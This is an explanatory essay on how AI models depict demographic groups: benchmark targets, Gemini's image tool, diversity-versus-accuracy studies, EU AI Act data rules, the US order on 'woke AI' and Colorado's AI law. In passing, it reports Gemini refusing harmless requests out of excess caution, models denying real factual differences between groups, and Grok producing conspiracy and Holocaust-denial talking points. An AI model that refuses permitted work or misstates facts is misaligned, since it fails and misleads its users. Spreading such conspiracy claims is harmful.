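In an August 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues asked each of six frontier language models 30 times to invent an American chief executive, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women hold 33.0% of American chief executive jobs and make up 49.8% of American residents, while equal shares for each gender would mean 50%. One could also argue that no proportion is right or wrong for invented people.

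Compared with any of the three figures, every model overrepresented women by at least 27 percentage points. The choice of figure would matter more for a model that depicted 42% of chief executives as women. That share would be 9 points too high compared with the workforce and 8 points too low compared with residents.

### From a reference to a target

Zheng and colleagues complain that researchers often measure how far outputs are from a reference distribution, such as workforce shares, without explaining why the outputs ought to match it. They think an evaluator has to make four decisions to turn a reference into a target:

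1. what the outputs share out, for what use, and what counts as one output;
2. whose representation counts, and why;
3. how much weight each of those people gets;
4. which data and categories turn those weights into numbers.

Their own answers treat the outputs as a whole. No single invented character can be an error, but over many requests a model shares out the possibility of appearing as a chief executive at all. The use they have in mind is ordinary stories and characters set in the present. The people who count are the residents of the country in the request, and each resident counts equally. This gives

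target share of a group = residents in the group / all residents

The formula has no term for the job, so the target for American nurses and cleaners is also 49.8% women.

Zheng and colleagues considered the workforce as an alternative and rejected it as a default. Who becomes a chief executive depends on schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination. Even perfect labour statistics can't separate the fair influences from the unfair ones, a point Zheng and colleagues take from the work of Hertweck and others on "life's bias". A developer who adopts the workforce as a target makes the model reproduce the effects of both. Zheng and colleagues would accept that when the purpose calls for it, such as simulating a labour market or reconstructing a historical event.

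The third decision is easy to overlook. If every category gets an equal share, the result depends on how a statistical agency draws up its categories. The American survey that Zheng and colleagues used has four categories of sexual orientation, and the Canadian one has three because it combines bisexual and pansexual people and has no "other" group. Equal shares would make 25% of American characters and 33% of Canadian ones straight, although about 95% of people in both countries describe themselves as straight. Counting people equally avoids this problem because splitting a category also splits its share.

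Zheng and colleagues then built a benchmark, AP-Bench, from 51,840 outputs. They covered 12 countries or regions and six jobs: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner. The main results come from requests that told the models to state each character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any values. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs q and the target P:

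JSD = H((q + P)/2) − (H(q) + H(P))/2

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The score is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, a model that made every character a woman would score 0.31 against an even split. The table averages the scores for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

| Model | Distance from residents | Distance from equal categories | Average change in individual comparisons |
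|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

These distances are large. Chance alone would produce a score of about 0.03, and on average 64% to 72% of a model's characters would have to change category to match the residents.

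Switching to equal categories lowers each model's overall score only slightly, because much larger changes for particular countries, jobs and characteristics partly cancel out. The two lowest-ranked models also swap places. A mixture of the two targets would have given every model a better score than either target alone.

Workforce figures have a similar effect. Suppose a model makes every nurse and every engineer a woman, in a country where women are half of residents, 90% of nurses and 20% of engineers. The model's share of women is 50 percentage points too high for both jobs when compared with residents, but 10 points too high for nurses and 80 for engineers when compared with the workforce. When Zheng and colleagues tried this comparison on American stories, the average gender score for each model rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, but the scores for individual jobs moved by about 0.15.

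The scores describe what models do when asked to state these characteristics. Without being asked, the models rarely stated any of them except gender. Asking can also change who the model depicts. In a separate test with nurses, engineers and chief executives, Gemini made 79% of characters women when the request didn't mention gender, but 48% when it asked for the character's gender to be stated. The share of women also varied by language in a preliminary test of another model, from 68% in English to 43% in Chinese.

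### Is residence less arbitrary than occupation?

The objection that injustice helped to produce workforce figures also applies to figures on residents, because immigration laws, borders and past exclusion all affect who lives in a country. Zheng and colleagues accept this and base their case on a narrower point, that a person can be a resident without getting the job.

A request for "a CEO in the United States" mentions both a place and a job, so letting only the place determine whose representation counts still needs a justification. Zheng and colleagues take the place to identify the society and the job to describe what the character does in it. They admit that the wording doesn't require this reading and adopt it as a premise. A user could just as well mean someone typical of American chief executives, and then the workforce is the natural reference.

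The benchmark doesn't cover age, but if its formula applied to age, about one in five images of American chief executives would show children. Zheng and colleagues could reply that a child can't run a large company, since they allow a trait to be incompatible with a role if someone can justify it. But then the job does affect the target for some traits, and somebody has to judge which. That is easy for the religion of a rabbi. It is harder to decide whether to compare engineers with all residents or only with people who have the relevant training, which may itself reflect unequal schooling.

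Populations other than the workforce and residents would also suit some purposes. Zheng and colleagues list citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language and the people who use the system, and Wei and colleagues compared image generators with the world's population.

Residence therefore seems no less arbitrary in itself. It suits the aim of not implying that some members of a society don't belong in a role. Workforce figures are better for a reader who will treat the characters as evidence of who actually runs companies. The stronger part of the argument is that the choice needs a justification, since many audits use labour statistics as if they were a neutral baseline, and adopting them as a standard is also a value judgement.

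Some people would want a group that has long been excluded to appear more often than its share of the population. If each of its members counts w times as much as other people, the target becomes

target share = w × s / (w × s + 1 − s)

where s is the group's population share. A group that makes up 10% of residents would get 25% of the characters if w were 3, and 36% if w were 5. Wanting the group to be more visible doesn't settle which. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose such corrections, but they want whoever proposes one to say which groups it covers, how large it is and who will appear less often as a result. On this formula, a developer who wanted to defend 77% women among chief executives would have to explain why each woman should count about 3.4 times as much as each man. No weight, however large, would justify 100%.

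### When a range of people is the wrong answer

In February 2024, Google withdrew the Gemini app's feature for generating pictures of people, which had shown a range of people where it shouldn't have. About three weeks after the feature became available, users began sharing images of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis that nobody had explicitly requested. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". A later US order on "woke AI" addressed similar complaints.

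Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. He said Google also wanted the feature to work well for users all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity.

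The tuning failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people. Raghavan agreed that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped it from generating images of people and promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it.

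Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked or what proportions it aimed for. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, Google had a public in mind, its users worldwide, but the phrase "a range of people" leaves open how much weight anyone gets. The historical pictures failed simply because the tuning treated a request for German soldiers in the 1940s like a request for a dog walker, though only the picture of the soldiers has to match historical facts.

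The same failure appears in other systems. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, both now old, on 756 groups of people from historical events. They couldn't include Gemini because Google had turned the feature off. For each group, they compared the races or genders in the picture with those of the people who took part. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories. If a picture of America's Founding Fathers shows White, Black and East Asian men, it is right to include White men and to leave out four other categories, but wrong to include the Black and East Asian men. It is therefore right about five of the seven categories and scores 71%.

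The researchers then added an instruction to show people "from diverse racial groups". The table gives the average results for DALL-E 3.

| Request | Racial categories correctly shown or left out | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With the instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

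In the last row, a language model first looked up who had taken part and added the answer to the request. This raised accuracy above its level without the instruction. The first row shows that DALL-E 3 drew too many racial groups even without the instruction, though some of the excess may come from software that misclassified faces. The historical record was also imperfect. GPT-4o labelled it from Wikipedia, and two people who checked 130 entries judged about 93% of the labels correct.

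### Telling factual and open-ended requests apart

In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) test factual and open-ended questions separately. They collected 19 American statistics, such as rates of employment, crime and diabetes. In the factual questions, they ask which gender or racial group has the highest or lowest rate. In the open-ended ones, they describe a situation in which someone has to guess about individuals. For example, a security guard who knows only the names, ages, genders and races of four people must decide which of them is least likely to have shoplifted. Here, they want a model to choose each group equally often.

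They prove that a model can't do both on the same question. If it gives the factual answer a share a of the time, and there are k groups to choose from, its evenness (the entropy of its answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1) can be at most

[−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two groups, a model's highest possible evenness score is 1 (perfectly even) if it is right half the time, 0.47 if it is right 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always right.

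A model can be both accurate and fair if it can tell factual questions from open-ended ones. GPT-4o named the correct gender in 96% of the factual questions, and its fairness score on the open-ended gender questions was 0.98 out of 1. All six language models in the study scored at least 0.96 on the open-ended questions. They were less accurate on race, where the best of them answered 55% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance. The four image generators scored close to chance on both gender and race, perhaps because a request to draw a person "representing the highest employment rate" makes little sense.

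The rule for open-ended questions is moral, although Huang and colleagues present it partly as a correction of faulty reasoning. They correctly point out that a higher crime rate in a group doesn't make every member more likely to offend, but a guard who knew nothing else would still guess slightly better by using the rate. The reason not to use it is that accusing people because of their group wrongs them, even when the statistic is accurate. The models didn't fully follow the rule. When the researchers put the relevant statistic before the scenario, models chose the group it pointed to 11 to 28 percentage points more often than chance.

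A model can get a perfect fairness score either through evenness or by giving similar answers to opposite questions. A model that depicted only men, whatever the request, would therefore get a perfect score, though it would do badly against Zheng and colleagues' target.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. More than half of the benchmarks also left open whether answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may teach them to treat any distinction between groups as a fault. The paper's examples from real products include Claude saying that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggesting Benedict Cumberbatch for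 the role of the last emperor of China.

Their alternative has 16,000 questions in eight sets. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it doesn't. The main measure, difference awareness, is

questions where the model draws the right distinction / questions that call for one

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores one third. A second measure checks whether the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't.

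Four of the sets are factual. In one question, a synagogue is hiring an executive director, and American law allows it to consider only Reform Jews. The other four rest on values. One asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and the expected answer is a Caucasian American rather than a Lakota tribal member. Another treats greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into certain jobs as correct. Many people would disagree with such answers, so Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they share rather than average across all eight.

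Tests of ten models showed that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire. For instance, telling a model to avoid bias can make it deny a factual difference.

Models may be able to identify relevant differences that their answers don't reflect. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. The researchers had models identify the relevant differences before deciding, which did significantly better across four benchmarks and ten models than asking for a decision at once. Wan and colleagues' remedy for historical pictures similarly establishes the facts before the model applies any rule about diversity.

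Some requests are hard to classify even in two steps. A request for a 1980s stock trader implies a historical setting, but a novelist may want an unusual trader. A teacher who asks for a scientist might want a realistic picture for a lesson on who works in laboratories, or an encouraging one for the classroom wall. Facts about scientists don't show which picture the teacher wants.

### Who chooses?

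An obvious answer is to let the user decide. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, published in April 2026, built a system for image generators that does this in several steps:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, national or world statistics, or proportions of their own.
2. If the target depends on statistics, a language model looks them up and records its sources and how confident it is.
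3. The system writes a separate request for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin".
4. It divides the number of pictures between these requests in the target proportions.

The researchers tested the system on 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person". With their main image generator, people with the two darkest of six skin types appeared in under 2% of pictures for high-status jobs such as doctor. When the target was an equal share for each skin type, this rose to 30%, close to the intended third. Three other generators also moved much closer to the target.

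Two earlier methods that reword the request overcorrected. One gave dark skin to at least 77% of the people at every level of job status. Nizam and Davis think this happened because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the words "dark skin" have a strong effect while "light skin" has little. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in captions that mention gender.

The system lets others inspect and dispute the target, but it doesn't remove the developer's influence. When the language model finds no reliable statistics, the system gives each skin type an equal share unless the user chooses otherwise. Zheng and colleagues criticise this kind of category-based rule. The researchers who tested the system also warn that someone could use it to exclude people. In one test, they gave most or all of the weight to a single group, and the outputs shifted accordingly.

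Automatic balancing can also conflict with what a user wants. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), which presents a tool for examining and changing who appears in generated images, describes a designer who needs pictures of children from a wide range of ethnicities doing science. The tool's parity setting balances age as well as race and gender, so it turns some of the children into adults.

Most people who ask for one picture of a doctor won't set a target, and it would make little sense to, because proportions exist only across the pictures made for thousands of users, and each user sees only a few of them. For these requests, the developer's default in practice sets the target, whether or not anyone at the company chose it deliberately.

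The public could help choose that default, but none of these studies asked a representative sample of people what they would want. The complaints about Gemini show that some users strongly disliked inaccurate historical pictures, but not what most people would prefer when a request is for a present-day doctor or chief executive. A useful survey would have to ask about factual and open-ended requests separately and show people whole sets of pictures, since people who like the idea of "a range of people" may still disagree about the proportions.

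Mucher and colleagues would leave the decision to public institutions. They describe a third-grader who asks her school's approved AI platform for a lawyer and gets a White man six times in a row. Her school chose the platform for her, and an audit would at least show the school how the outputs of the product it was buying compare with census figures. Mucher and colleagues deliberately don't propose requiring AI companies to meet demographic targets, because in their reading of American constitutional law, a public institution that did so might be compelling speech, while one that only measured the outputs would be on safer ground.

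## What do laws and government buyers require?

The European Union requires developers of certain AI systems to look for harmful bias in their data and reduce it, even when the data are accurate. The US government asks that the language models it buys be factually accurate, and objects to ideological judgements that developers build in without telling users. Neither sets a target distribution. Most of these rules are new or not yet in force, so nobody knows how strictly officials will apply them.

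### Accurate but unjust data under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its most detailed data rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, they have to:

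- set out their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- identify gaps that prevent them from complying, and how to address them;
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors;
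- allow for the place and setting in which people will use the system.

The first duty comes close to requiring developers to state a worldview. In the hiring example, the developer would have to write down that "hired" stands for "qualified". Writing the assumption down doesn't test it, but it lets an auditor challenge it. If a work test then showed that the managers had wrongly rejected 20 people in group B, those people's labels would be errors, and the developer would have to correct them as far as possible.

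Developers have to examine data for bias even when it is accurate, as when a bank's income figures correctly record a wage gap between men and women. Lawmakers had such cases in mind in Recital 67, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it warns that bias can be inherent in datasets, "especially when historical data is being used", and that a system's results can then perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination.

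But the developer doesn't have to remove every unjust pattern. Article 10 sets no fairness test and doesn't specify which measures are "appropriate", so much depends on older discrimination law. In the EU, a neutral-looking rule that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The bank could argue that it needs to know people's incomes to judge whether they can repay. If a court agreed, the wage gap could lawfully carry over into lending. Wachter and colleagues read European law more ambitiously and would probably expect more of the bank.

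Article 10 of the EU AI Act does little to regulate whom a generative model depicts. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations* (2025) finds that most of the act's non-discrimination rules apply only to high-risk systems. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it makes every fictional chief executive a woman.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the act to give most stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*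 (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Developers therefore have no official standard for deciding when data are "sufficiently representative".

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly bought time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is largely true of the duties to examine and mitigate bias, which the amendment left as they were, but the amendment did make a real change to the rules on sensitive data.

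### Permission to use sensitive data

A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing, or guessing, which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so testing a model for differences between men and women is legally easier than testing for differences between ethnic groups.

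The original AI Act made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning broadly the companies that develop them. The amendment deleted that paragraph and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a. Anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
2. Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and protect people's privacy.
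3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that is sooner.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

The exception now also covers deployers (the organisations that use high-risk systems) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's reason, given in the amendment's ninth recital, is that a deployer's own actions can cause bias. In the hiring example, the same scores could remove the managers' bias or worsen it, depending on how the employer used them, and the software's developer might never learn which.

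For everyone the amendment newly covers, Article 4a only gives permission and expressly creates no duty to test for bias. The developer of an ordinary chatbot may check how it treats different ethnic groups but doesn't have to. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10, and according to the recital, they can use sensitive data to prepare before the duty begins.

Wider use of such data also carries risks for the people it describes. National Law Review reports that the EU's two data protection bodies reviewed the proposal in January 2026 and recommended that organisations use sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary and within a clearly defined scope. The final text applies the strict necessity requirement to everyone who uses the data for this purpose.

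Some of the conditions may get in the way of a good audit. Read literally, the fourth makes it hard to give the data to an independent auditor. The fifth means a developer who retrains the model a year later may have to collect the data again to see whether the bias has returned. The first is easier to meet than it looks, because a developer could point out that guessing which group each person belongs to can hide much of the gap between groups.

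### What American agencies ask of the models they buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. The budget office's director explained how agencies should carry it out in a memo known as M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the order's two principles:

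- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. They must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

For factual questions, this clearly favours describing the world as it is. A model should say that women hold about a third of American chief executive jobs, and it shouldn't portray the German army of the 1940s as racially mixed, as Gemini's pictures did.

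Only the second principle applies to a request for a story about a chief executive, because the user isn't asking for facts, and that principle doesn't settle whom the model should depict. Making half of these characters women could count as an ideological judgement, but matching the workforce's proportions also needs a justification, as Zheng and colleagues argued. Because the rule includes the word "intentionally", it is hard to say that anyone broke it when models make most fictional chief executives women and nobody can show that a developer chose that result.

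The order's wording is less neutral than the memo's. The order refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Vought's memo leaves out "such as DEI".

Agencies have to check compliance mainly through documents. At a minimum, they request the acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. They can also ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

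The argument for the order is that officials and the public need reliable answers, and that a company's political views shouldn't influence government work unseen. This partly addresses the objection that nobody has authorised developers to choose an ideal, though developers may still build in a value judgement as long as users can see it.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supports the memo's aim but doubts that the memo will achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves, that the memo doesn't set how much detail they must give, and that agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Her organisation and others told the budget office that Grok had produced conspiracy theories about "white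 genocide" and talking points from Holocaust denial, but the administration went on expanding Grok's use. If that is right, the government isn't applying its principles evenly.

GPT-4o answered nearly all of Huang and colleagues' factual questions about gender correctly, so Hickok goes too far in arguing that language models have no way to determine what is factual. Her criticism of vendors evaluating their own models doesn't depend on that claim, because vendors choose which tests to run and report.

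Many vendors doubted that they could promise neutrality. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, received more than 75 comments on a draft contract clause in the summer of 2026. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), a coalition of contractors objected that a company that only passes on someone else's model can't guarantee the model's neutrality. The data company Palantir made a similar complaint and asked the GSA to withdraw the rule.

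The final clause, mandatory since 19 October 2026, is milder. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that it drops the term "unbiased AI principles" almost everywhere and calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, thought the change reflected how unworkable the original requirement was.

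Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that people disagree about what is ideological, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw the same risk even in the word "objectivity", but thought the shorter clause left less room for political pressure.

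The Pentagon has kept the principles in its guidance. Harper reports that in a memo of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them templates for choosing which documents to request, instructing vendors and writing contracts. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company may therefore have to promise "reasonable efforts" in one federal contract and compliance with the full principles in another.

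### Unequal effects without intent

The order covers what language models write. When a model helps to choose employees or borrowers, older discrimination law matters more. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice has unequal effects. Nobody has to prove intent in a disparate-impact case. In employment, such a case has three stages:

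1. The applicants show that a practice excludes one group much more often than another. Under a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less unequal effects.

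In the hiring example, group B's hiring rate is only 60% of A's, so the employer would have to justify its practice. If the managers had judged everyone correctly, the employer could probably do this by showing that the job requires the qualification, but probably not if they had wrongly rejected 20 people. A court would need evidence from outside the files, such as a work test, to find out which was true. The third stage gives employers a reason to look for better labels.

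Federal enforcement has declined since April 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these cases themselves, and states can enforce their own laws. Massachusetts reached its settlement with the lender Earnest in July 2025.

The administration made its argument against disparate impact in a lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination", which required developers and users of AI systems to take steps to prevent such discrimination. xAI challenged the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. Under the first, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes as "compelled discrimination", a company liable for unequal statistics will adjust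 its model until the numbers match, and where places are limited, helping one group means intentionally disadvantaging another. The second, "authorized discrimination", concerned the law's exemption for systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The first argument is persuasive if a company can close a gap only by treating groups differently, as in the version of the hiring example where the managers were fair and B had fewer qualified applicants.

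The department's argument is much weaker if the gap comes from a bad measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues' new label removed most of the measured racial gap without using race as an input. Someone who benefited from the old error may lose a place, but the model applies the same standard to everyone. The argument also depends on companies being liable for "statistics alone". Where companies can defend a practice as necessary, as in employment cases, they have less reason to aim for equal numbers.

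### Colorado's new law

No court made a final ruling on these arguments before Colorado replaced its 2024 law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of that law on 27 April 2026. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, and the old law never took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

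The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead requires developers to describe the kinds of data they trained on, as far as they know, and the system's known limitations. Organisations that use a system for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must tell people they use it. If someone is turned down, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

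These rights deal with mistakes about individuals much better than with bias in training data. An applicant from group B could correct a wrong exam result. She couldn't demand a correction to her score, because the law excludes scores and predictions. She would also have no right to correct the data the model learned from, which records managers' decisions about other people. A human reviewer might notice that she was qualified. But a pattern that affects 20 people shows up only when someone compares the groups, and these provisions don't require anyone to do that.

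Colorado has therefore withdrawn from the dispute over whether models should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Older laws against discrimination still apply. According to a summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189*, an earlier version of the bill, the measure gives individuals no new right to sue but sets out how developers and users share fault in cases under existing law.

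Enforcement may be lenient at first. The Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind future decisions, and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they exempt smaller businesses, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size.

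### Could one dataset satisfy both sides of the Atlantic?

The European and American federal rules probably won't often apply to the same product. Article 10 covers high-risk systems whatever technology they use, while the American order covers language models that agencies buy. Both would apply to a company that sold the same CV-screening assistant, built on a language model, to a German employer and an American agency.

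| | Article 10 (high-risk systems in the EU) | Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the data | Correct them as far as possible | Give truthful answers to factual questions |
| Accurate data that record injustice | Look for likely harm or unlawful discrimination, and mitigate it | Report the facts accurately |
| Deliberate changes to a pattern | Sometimes necessary | No hidden ideological judgements |
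| Where people will use the system | The data must suit the setting | No matching rule |

Correcting the managers' 20 mistakes and recording where the data came from would suit both customers. The German employer's system would need German records, but Article 10 lets developers meet its data standards with a combination of datasets, so the company could add those records to a shared core dataset. If the company had collected information about applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a, it would have to keep that information out of the shared data, because the agency couldn't have access to it and the company would eventually have to delete it.

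A conflict is most likely over historical bias. Suppose the records are accurate, 50 people in A and 30 in B are qualified, and the company reweights the data to give both groups a hiring rate of 40%. In Europe, the company might describe this as an appropriate measure against bias, although Article 10 doesn't require equal rates. The American agency might consider it an ideological judgement. Disclosing the weights would help, since the order allows judgements that users can readily see. But the agency might still choose another vendor, and disclosure wouldn't protect either customer from a claim that it had treated applicants differently because of their group.

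The company could train two models on the same dataset and apply the weights only to the European model, since weights don't alter the records. A better label or a fairer test of skill might narrow the gap enough to make separate models unnecessary, but not if the difference in qualifications is real.

The two sets of rules may also overlap only briefly. Article 10 starts to apply to CV-screening software on 2 December 2027, and Vought's memo expires on 11 December unless the budget office extends it. The executive order would remain in force until a president revoked it.
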